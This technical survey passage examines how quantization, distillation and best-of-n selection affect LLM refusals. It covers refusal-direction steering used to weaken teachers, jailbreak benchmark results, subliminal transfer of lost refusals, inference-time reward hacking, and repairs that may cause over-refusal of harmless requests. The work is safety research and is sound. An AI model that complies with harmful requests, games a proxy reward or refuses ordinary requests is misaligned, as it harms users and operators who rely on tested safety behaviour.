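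Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build moved 0.80 units towards compliance along this direction, and the build with the reversed error moved slightly the other way. But an MXFP4 build moved 0.61 units without producing more harmful continuations. On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build moved 1.42 units, but its compliance didn't rise. Across 15 builds of Qwen, Kaya found no significant correlation between the movement and the behaviour. Across 14 builds of Llama, the correlation was only just significant, and the build with twice the error moved towards compliance even though its compliance dropped the most.

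Kadadekar found that the refusal direction had barely rotated in any quantized build examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Its cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97. The spread of the first token's probabilities and the model's calibration didn't distinguish dangerous builds from harmless ones either. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of all the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so an operator can't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

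For a rounded cache, examining the model's internals may be more useful. According to *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (ICML 2026), the effect of rounding depends on whether the channels that carry refusal are also the ones with unusually large values. If all of a token's channels share one scale and refusal depends on the smaller values, rounding can erase the refusal. A 20-prompt diagnostic estimates how much giving each channel its own scale would help, and sorts models by how they fail. This explanation would fit Qwen-2.5-7B, whose refusals survived a 4-bit cache only with per-channel scales.

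### The wording of refusals

The most successful predictor in the audit was how a build phrases its refusals. An undamaged model tends to refuse in a few stock phrases, but in the damaged builds the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar combined four measurements into a score: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average refusal length. The score uses each measurement's change from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and weighted by how strongly it correlated with lost refusals in the audit.

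With a cut-off of 0.10, the score classified 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for a full safety test. Those 22 included all ten builds that had lost refusals but maintained their quality. The best single measurement, the change in the proportion of distinct openings, identified nine of the ten when it also classified 23 builds as low-risk.

Kadadekar set the weights and the cut-off using the same 45 builds on which the score was then tested. Kadadekar also left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the other 44 and scored the missing one. All ten were caught again, but the other 44 still included other builds of the same model, so the check doesn't show how well the score would work on a new model. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating the score before using it with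 other software.

It also saves less work than it seems to. To measure how a build words its refusals, an operator still has to send it harmful requests and collect the replies. The only step saved is judging those replies, which is usually easy to automate.

### Which decisions are close enough to flip

Some researchers have tried to predict which individual decisions will change instead of predicting the average. They start from the margin, the gap between the scores of the two leading options. In the burglary example, "I" scored 2 and "Sure" scored 0, so the margin in favour of refusing was 2. Quantization changes a margin m into something like

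m′ = c·m + b + noise.

If c is below 1, all margins shrink. Greedy decoding still picks the same token, but a service that samples behaves as if someone had raised the temperature to 1/c. With c = 0.8, the chance of "I" falls from 88% to 83%. An offset b pushes every decision in the same direction, which shifts the average. Noise flips close decisions in both directions and can leave the average unchanged.

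Researchers disagree about which term matters most. According to Kaya's summary, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested this on a small model that chooses between named options and found an offset instead of shrinkage. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies quantized reward models, where the margin is the difference between two replies' scores, and models the change as pure noise. If the noise has a typical size σ, a decision with margin m flips with a probability of about Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% for a margin of one σ and 2% for two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at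 least 88.9% of the flips had margins below two σ.

Whatever the mechanism, decisions with small margins are more likely to change. In Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit test, when an item that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the flipped item had the smaller original margin 91% of the time. Hua and colleagues saw the same tendency in their bias tests. For refusals, Kaya cites a workshop paper by Razan and Shivam (2026), in which the weakest refusals were the ones that broke, though more broke than random noise would predict.

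Fernhill could measure the margins on its 16-bit model before choosing a build. If few harmful requests are near the decision boundary, rounding can change the rate only slightly. If many are, Fernhill would know which prompts to watch but not whether the rate will rise or fall, because that depends on the build. The test prompts also have to resemble real traffic. Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit model changed 4.3% of its decisions on material like its training data and 21.4% on unfamiliar questions.

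### Quantizing with safety in mind

Several groups have developed methods that try to protect or restore refusals. They intervene at different stages.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, harden the model before anyone quantizes it. After normal alignment training, they compare the safety loss with random noise added to the weights and with the same noise subtracted, then adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this favours weights that stay safe when changed slightly. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that one such step lowers the average harm from random noise. In Kaya's results, however, random noise had an average effect close to zero while one particular rounding error moved Llama's score by 10 points, so protection against average noise may not protect against the rounding error in a given build.

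The highest-scoring build in Wee and colleagues' comparison came from a method that works during quantization. Their tool rescales and rotates the weights before rounding, in a way that would leave the model's output unchanged at full precision. It chooses these transformations to minimize

KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized),

where "chat" is the aligned model and "base" is the same model before alignment training. The first term pulls the build towards the aligned model. The second pushes it away from the unaligned one, and it counts only the 500 tokens on which the two differ most. The method needs no safety data, only 128 samples of encyclopedia text, but it does need the base model.

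The tests used 4-bit weights and activations, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench at full precision, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with the new one, so the new method recovered about half of the remaining loss. On Qwen2-7B it recovered 0.3 of 2.9 points. The Llama gain may be partly luck, because the score moved irregularly between 58.1 and 60.1 as the parameter α varied, and the main result used the best-scoring α. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, which isn't the same as refusing a harmful request.

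Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, a method that repairs a build after quantization. It sends the same prompts to the original model and the quantized build, labels the original's reply as preferred and the build's as dispreferred, and trains the build on these pairs with direct preference optimization. To limit side effects, it updates only the weights that most influence the replies and rounds the updates to the build's number format.

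One 4-bit build of Llama-2 fulfilled 42.2% of harmful requests before repair. Updating 60% of its weights lowered the rate to 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3%, but updating only 20% left it at 13.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the preference pairs, because ordinary preference training reached nearly the same rates and differed mainly in taking 3.8 to 9.6 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. The choice of data also matters, since the repaired build's rate ended up about 13 points above the original's when the prompts came from sets with harmful or manipulative examples.

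For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the influential weights at 16 bits. At temperature 0.7, the original Llama-2 fulfilled 25.8% of requests, the AWQ build 30.3%, and the mixed-precision build 25.7%. Keeping those weights at 16 bits removed the increase but uses more memory. If 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest use 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight.

Quantization can also repair safety damage caused by fine-tuning. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) train simple classifiers on the aligned model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, choosing the scales and cut-offs so that harmless requests produce nearly the same activations as before and harmful requests produce activations that the classifiers clearly label as harmful. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on data with up to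 20% malicious examples, the average share of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 47.9% to 47.2%.

The 8-bit build is then much safer than the 16-bit model it came from, so a safety result for the 16-bit model would understate the 8-bit build's safety. A repaired build is a new policy, so if Fernhill repaired its 4-bit copy, it would have to test the repaired file. The tests would have to include harmless requests, since the repair could also make the assistant refuse tenants' ordinary questions.

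## Distillation: what a student model inherits from an aligned teacher

Unlike a quantized build, which starts from weights that someone tested, a distilled student has weights of its own. If Fernhill wanted an even cheaper assistant, it could distil its model into a much smaller one. The way distillation works gives little reason to expect the student to be safe just because its teacher is.

### Three ways to train a student

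Let P(y|x) be the teacher's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the student's. The simplest form of distillation collects replies from the teacher and trains the student to make them more likely. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is

−E[log Q(y|x)], with y drawn from P.

This equals KL(P ‖ Q) plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimizing it moves Q closer to P. The method needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can prompt the teacher can use it.

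A developer who can also read the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match them. The loss is then

E[Σ_t KL(P_t ‖ Q_t)],

where P_t and Q_t are the two models' distributions over the next token after the same preceding text. That text comes from the teacher or from a dataset. In the burglary example, a single sampled reply shows the student either "I" or "Sure", while the probabilities show it the 88% and the 12% at once.

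On-policy distillation uses text that the student writes. The student replies to a prompt, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position of that reply, and the loss is

E[Σ_t KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)], with y drawn from Q.

On-policy training covers situations that never arise in the teacher's replies. A teacher that always refuses never writes "Sure", so its replies can't teach a student to refuse after writing it. During on-policy training, a student that writes "Sure" gets the teacher's probabilities for what should follow.

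Swapping P and Q also changes the penalty. Suppose the teacher refuses a request 99.9% of the time and the student 80%. If we count only whether each reply is a refusal, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.22 nats and KL(Q ‖ P), the on-policy loss, is 0.88. The on-policy loss is higher because it heavily penalizes replies that the student gives often and the teacher almost never gives.

### What a low average loss allows

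All three losses are averages over the training prompts. If a share h of those prompts are harmful requests, then

average divergence = (1 − h) · (divergence on harmless prompts) + h · (divergence on harmful prompts).

Suppose h is 0.1% and training brings the average divergence down to 0.01 nats. The divergence on the harmful requests can still be as high as 0.01/0.001, or 10 nats. If the teacher always refuses and the student refuses with probability r, KL(P ‖ Q) is at least ln(1/r). At 10 nats, r can be as low as about 0.005%, so the student can comply almost every time. The on-policy loss has the same weakness. If the teacher complies once in a thousand times, a student that always complies can have a divergence of only 6.9 nats.

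Smaller failures are even easier to miss. A student that refuses half of the requests its teacher always refuses can have a divergence of 0.69 nats on those requests. At h = 0.1%, this adds 0.0007 nats to the average, which is too little to notice on a training curve.

If the training prompts contain no harmful requests, the loss doesn't measure how the student responds to them. Whether the student refuses such requests then depends on the model it started from and on the side effects of training.

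### Losing refusals while learning ordinary tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured those side effects in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled three chat models into smaller chat models: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the students, which already refused many harmful requests, on about 11,400 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from those answers and half from the teacher's token probabilities.

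Each student was trained once with its chat template around every prompt and once with plain-text prompts. All safety tests used the chat template, as a normal service would. The table shows compliance rates on two of the four benchmarks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | Trained on plain text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
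| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

With the chat template, every rate rose, and two more than tripled. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, no student's rate rose by more than 8.3 points, so an evaluator who ran only those two benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

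The teacher doesn't cause all of it. When the students were trained on the reference answers with the chat template and no teacher, Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and Qwen 31.9% on HarmBench, slightly more than with distillation. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher, at 39.8% on HarmBench against 22.5% without one. The teachers may also have been less safe than the original chat models. One of the paper's tables describes them as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on the same data with its chat template raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%.

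Budathoki and colleagues also tested the template with only the student or only the teacher using it. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used it and 16.9% when only the teacher did, compared with 51.4% when both did. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but these numbers suggest that the large loss occurs only when both models use the template. Llama's HarmBench results are harder to explain, because the rate was higher when neither model used the template (29.8%) than when only one did (11.4% and 13.4%).

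They suggest distilling on plain text and serving the student with its chat template. The benefit depends on the serving software applying the template correctly. In tests without the template, the Gemma student trained on plain text fulfilled 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the model before distillation.

Distillation also changed the models' internals. The refusal direction had hardly rotated in Kadadekar's quantized builds, but distillation with the chat template reduced its cosine similarity with the original direction to between 0.53 and 0.75. Plain-text training left the similarity at 0.97 or above.

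### Students of reasoning models

Many small reasoning models are distilled from larger ones, and their training often leaves out the teacher's safety stage. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which was trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek made two of R1's students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by fine-tuning other companies' models on about 800,000 samples from R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these two students and documented no separate safety training for them.

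Early tests found that distillation had made these students less safe, as expected. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports lower safety in every test and recommends a new round of safety training after distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the whole series of students with the models they were built from and also found a loss of safety. Additional safety training then made the students safer than those original models, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

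The results of that extra training depend heavily on the teacher. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter student to analyse and resist attacks, using explanations from three teachers. Across four safety benchmarks, attacks succeeded 2–14% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, 10–51% with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 53–77% when the student learned from its own explanations.

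However, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied a method that distils reasoning about safety rules. The teacher reads a request and the relevant written policy, reasons about them and answers. A classifier filters the results, and the student trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. The training data contain many harmful requests, so the averaging problem is much smaller here.

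The table shows how often jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded against four of the students. The teachers are themselves students of R1.

| Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.7% | 48.1% | 24.8% | 35.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.0% | 14.4% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.4% | 16.4% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
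| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.0% | 11.6% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44.1% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.6% | 15.4% | 35.5% | 21.0% |

The larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies on the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. Llama-3.2-1B became much less safe after learning from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, and Qwen2.5-7B was least safe after learning from the largest one. Students lost more ability when they learned from small teachers. Qwen2.5-14B solved 44% of a set of school mathematics problems after learning from the smallest teacher and 87% after the largest.

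Pathmanathan and Huang trace many of the remaining failures to the student's original weights, whose behaviour the training did not fully remove. When they drew eight replies per prompt, the students often gave safe replies to prompts they had failed on the first try. The unsafe replies were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before training, in both token probabilities and internal activations. When they always returned the reply whose activations least resembled the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28–35% on average, in relative terms.

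### Harm that the teacher's replies didn't contain

Checking the teacher's replies before training may not show what the student will do. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) taught models to judge whether a question about demographic groups requires recognizing a real difference between them. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a programmer. For each of 4,800 training questions, the teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, received the correct answer and wrote a short explanation for the student to imitate.

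The student, Llama-3-8B, improved in accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, but many of its explanations became more harmful, which Pan and colleagues call "harm drift". In one example, the student correctly said that a diocese could prefer Catholics, but justified this by claiming that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. Pan and colleagues used a toxicity classifier and then a language-model judge to compare the student's explanations with those it gave before training. Its explanations were more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test questions (26.8%). The teacher's explanations had the same kinds of problem on only 2.0% of prompts, so the student can't simply have copied most of these problems from the teacher.

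In the repair stage, the teacher wrote safer explanations for the flagged questions, and the student trained on these together with the original data. The number of cases fell to 119, and accuracy stayed about the same. But the repair used the same test questions that the audit had flagged, so the drop doesn't show how well the repair works on new questions. Four outside benchmarks provide better evidence. On two of them, the repaired model's replies were significantly less toxic than the original model's. A hate-speech classifier gave the repaired model worse scores on two benchmarks, which Pan and colleagues attribute mainly to the classifier's mistakes.

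### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that is never mentioned in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

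A preference for cats is harmless, but a teacher's willingness to help with crimes might spread in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of it does. They weakened two teachers, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by pushing their activations back along the refusal direction with increasing strength. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the unweakened teacher. The transfer ratio is

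(student's compliance rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate),

so 0 means that nothing carried over and 1 means that everything did. The rates come from 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

| Strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
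| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Qwen student's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 60%, even though its training data contained no such requests. The Llama student's rate changed little until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals. These rates are rough because they are based on only 100 prompts, and the 95% interval for the 60% figure is 50% to 69%.

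"Subliminal" may be too strong a word for this result. König and colleagues trained the student on ordinary replies and removed only the garbled ones. A teacher with weakened refusals might give fewer warnings or agree more eagerly even on harmless topics, and the student could have learned from these visible habits. The experiment also had no control that pushed the activations in a random direction.

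Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) responded to the original finding in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on its rank. They found that animal preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

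Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After LoRA training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with none. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit traits reliably. This makes accidental transfer less worrying, but the same sensitivity could hide a trait from an evaluator who tests with a different system prompt from the one the service uses. König's students also trained with LoRA, at rank 16, so it is unknown whether students would inherit a teacher's loss of refusals under full fine-tuning.

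### Distilling refusals on purpose

Distillation can also transfer safety if the loss targets it. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations, which makes it refuse all requests, even harmless ones. It then finds the 50 tokens whose probability this raises most consistently, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The student, an unmodified copy of the model, writes replies to 100 harmful requests. Its on-policy loss counts only those 50 tokens, so training puts little pressure on other tokens.

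Qwen3-4B's average compliance rate across seven safety benchmarks fell from 2.9% to 0.9% under greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 19.3% to 7.3%. Llama-3-8B's average fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming changed by less than one point for all four models tested. None of these tests measures whether the models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, a likely side effect of learning from a teacher that refuses everything.

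*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two teachers to repair a model after an attacker has fine-tuned it on a useful task mixed with harmful examples. The student starts as a copy of the attacked model. On harmful prompts, it learns to match the token probabilities of the original, safe model. On task prompts, it learns to match those of the attacked model, so that it keeps the skill. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm trains on fixed examples and doesn't sample replies from the student.

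In one test, the attack taught Llama-2-7B to write database queries and raised its compliance rate to 62.1%. Repair with 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful prompts lowered the rate to 2.4% and slightly improved the queries. When Guo and colleagues then changed the template, the rate rose to 19.7%. They describe this rebound as a limit of every repair method they tried, but their results for the original model change how the rebound should be interpreted.

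| Template used in the test | Original safe model | Repaired student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2's chat template | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Minimal template | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| Attacker's template | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The student reproduced its safety teacher almost exactly, including the teacher's weakness under the minimal template. This match depended on repairing the student with the chat template. When the repair used the minimal template instead, the student still fulfilled 35.6% of harmful requests under the chat template.

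In both methods, the student has the same architecture as its safety teacher and starts from the same weights or a fine-tuned version of them, so neither method compresses the model. The results show that refusals transfer well when the training data includes harmful prompts, but they don't show that a much smaller model would learn refusals equally well.

### What Fernhill could conclude about a student

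If Fernhill switched to a distilled student, the 2% measured on the teacher would be weak evidence about the student. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, students of the same 14-billion-parameter teacher had compliance rates from 14.0% to 44.1% on the same prompts. No proof or useful bound connects the student's behavior to the teacher's, so Fernhill would have to test the student as a new model.

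Training details can still help Fernhill choose which student to test first. A student is more promising if it started from a model that already refused harmful requests, if its training data included such requests, and if training used the same template as the service. If users can see a reasoning model's reasoning, the safety test should cover that reasoning as well as the final answer.

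## Best-of-n selection: how choosing among samples moves the risk

Fernhill's service draws four replies to every question and returns the one its scoring model ranks highest. A scoring model is often a reward model reused from alignment training, but there are other ways to choose a reply. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists one method that rates replies by the answering model's own confidence and another that runs a knockout tournament between pairs of replies.

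### The range for a harmful reply

Suppose that a single reply to some prompt is harmful with probability p, and that the service draws n independent replies. If all n are harmful, it has to return a harmful one, which happens with probability p^n. If none is harmful, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n, it has to return a safe one. The probability that the user gets a harmful reply therefore lies between

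p^n and 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The range holds for any rule that returns one of the n replies. The risk is at the lower end if the rule picks a safe reply whenever there is one, and at the upper end if it does the same with harmful replies.

| p | n | Selector prefers safe replies | Random choice | Selector prefers harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 4 | 0.8% | 30% | 76% |
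| 90% | 4 | 66% | 90% | 99.99% |

When harm is rare, the ceiling is close to n times p, which is the earlier M-fold bound with M = n. When harm is common, the range is so wide that an evaluator has to find out which replies the selector tends to pick. A scoring model trained to reward helpfulness may well rank a detailed answer to a burglar above a polite refusal.

For two replies, one extra number settles the matter. Let w be the probability that a harmful reply outscores a safe one to the same prompt. The selected reply is then harmful with probability

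p² + 2p(1 − p)·w.

With p = 10%, the risk is 4.6% if w is 0.2 and 15.4% if w is 0.8. Selection lowers the risk when w is below 0.5 and raises it when w is above 0.5.

How much selection can change the compliance rate depends on how compliance varies across prompts, which an average doesn't show. If a model complies with every harmful request 1% of the time, best-of-4 can produce a rate anywhere from practically zero to 3.9%. If it always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others, the rate stays at 1% whichever sample is selected. Fernhill can still use its average rate in the two formulas, because the true range for a mixture of prompts always lies within the range they give.

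### What the KL divergence leaves out

Papers on best-of-n often report how far selection moves the policy, measured as a KL divergence from the policy that returns single replies. The formula follows from a result that Balashankar and colleagues use. If a reply's score beats a share u of the model's replies to the same prompt, selection makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely. With n = 4, the top reply becomes four times as likely and the median reply half as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected replies:

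log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n among them. This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. The derivation assumes that no two replies tie. In general the formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers presented it as exact, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

This formula depends only on n, so the bound is the same whether the scoring model ranks every safe reply above every harmful one or does the opposite. Yet with p = 30% and n = 4, the harm rate is 0.8% in the first case and 76% in the second.

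A rare harm can also become many times more common with very little divergence. If we only count whether a reply is harmful, raising the harm rate from 0.1% to 1.6% contributes 0.03 nats, a tiny part of the 1.84 that best-of-16 allows. A safety bound based on 1.84 nats would permit a harm rate of about 36%, so the simple counting argument, which caps the rate at 1.6%, is far more informative.

### When higher scores stop meaning better replies

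A score is a measurable proxy for the quality the operator cares about. With more candidates, the winner comes from higher in the range of scores, where errors in the proxy matter most.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies to a prompt are harmful. The scoring model ranks 99% of these harmful replies below every safe reply and the other 1% above every safe reply, so it is right in 99% of comparisons between a harmful and a safe reply. The table shows how often the service returns a harmful reply.

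| Number of replies, n | Harmful replies returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

When n is small, selection removes the harmful replies with low scores. As n grows, the service becomes more likely to draw a harmful reply that is overrated, and it then always returns that reply.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define this pattern in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They consider a selection method in which increasing a setting, such as n, raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, the average true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. They call that value the hacking threshold, which is 3 in the example above. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder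 tends to be the one who most overestimated the item.

Their main theorem is that the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it doesn't imply that every selector eventually does harm.

The theorem also needs a condition that its statement omits. Suppose replies are safe if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and harmful otherwise. The share of safe replies rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45 and climbs again to 63% at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. An operator who finds a peak at a small n shouldn't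 assume that the share of safe replies will keep falling as n grows.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to one summarization prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the highest-scoring replies. As n increased, true reward rose and then fell. Even when the proxy was wrong for just the top 5%, a well-tuned softer selection rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

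A second test used proxies whose errors arose in training. A large reward model served as the ground truth, and the researchers trained small proxies with 44 million parameters to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped. They then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the selected replies got better and then worse as n grew. Other proxies were so poor that any selection made the replies worse.

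The proposed remedy, HedgeTune, estimates the best n from a batch of replies that have both a proxy score and a true score. Fernhill could use safety labels as the true scores, but the labels have to come from something more reliable than the selector.

Best-of-n selection can improve average quality while producing more bad outcomes. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 prompts from a film-review dataset. As n rose from 1 to 32, the mean true reward increased, but the number of unacceptable replies that the reward model rated as good also rose, from 104 to 210.

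### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Selection can only return something that the model writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this through coverage,

C = E[π*(y)/π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π*,

where π_ref is the model that supplies the candidates and π* is the better policy that the operator would like to match. If the model writes a good reply once in 50 attempts and π* always returns one of those, in the same proportions, C is 50. A high C means poor coverage.

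The other quantity is ε, the scoring model's root-mean-square error on the language model's own replies. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection algorithm, there is some case in which its average true reward falls short of that of π* by at least ¼·√C·ε. With C = 50 and ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that shortfall is at least about 0.09, however many replies are sampled.

For best-of-N, their upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

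C/N + √N·ε.

As the service draws more replies, the first part shrinks because the service is more likely to find a good one. The second part grows because the service is also more likely to find one that the scoring model overrates. The paper also constructs cases in which the actual shortfall grows like the second part, so this growth isn't just an artifact of the proof.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can count. It draws N replies and uses their scores to find a cut-off λ at which the weights

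max(0, (score − λ)/β)

average 1. It then goes through a batch of replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. The parameter β controls the caution, separately from N. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as N increases.

This design limits how much selection can raise the rate of rare harms. If scores run from 0 to 1, the cut-off can't fall below −β, so no weight exceeds 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.5, no reply becomes more than three times as likely, apart from sampling error. A harm rate of 0.1% could then rise to at most 0.3%, whether the service draws 16 replies or 16,000.

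Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 replies lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which was not statistically significant. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N far above what most services would use.

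### Softer rules

Soft best-of-n also samples n candidates, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. With two replies scoring 0.9 and 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the rule picks the higher-scoring one 69% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice, which leaves the harm rate at p.

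As n increases, the selected replies approach the distribution

π_ref(y)·exp(score(y)/λ)/Z,

which has the same form as the ideal policy of alignment training, with λ in place of β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* contains a proof that for scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ = 0.5 and n = 16, this is 0.09 nats. With λ = 0.1, it is 344 nats, which is no guarantee at all. The theorem connects the service to an ideal policy for the given scores, so if the scores favour harmful replies, the ideal policy does too.

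Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse soft selection with an imperfect scoring model. In their theory and experiments, soft selection reduces the damage from over-optimization, especially when the scoring model is poor. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score, so an unfamiliar reply needs a higher original score to be chosen.

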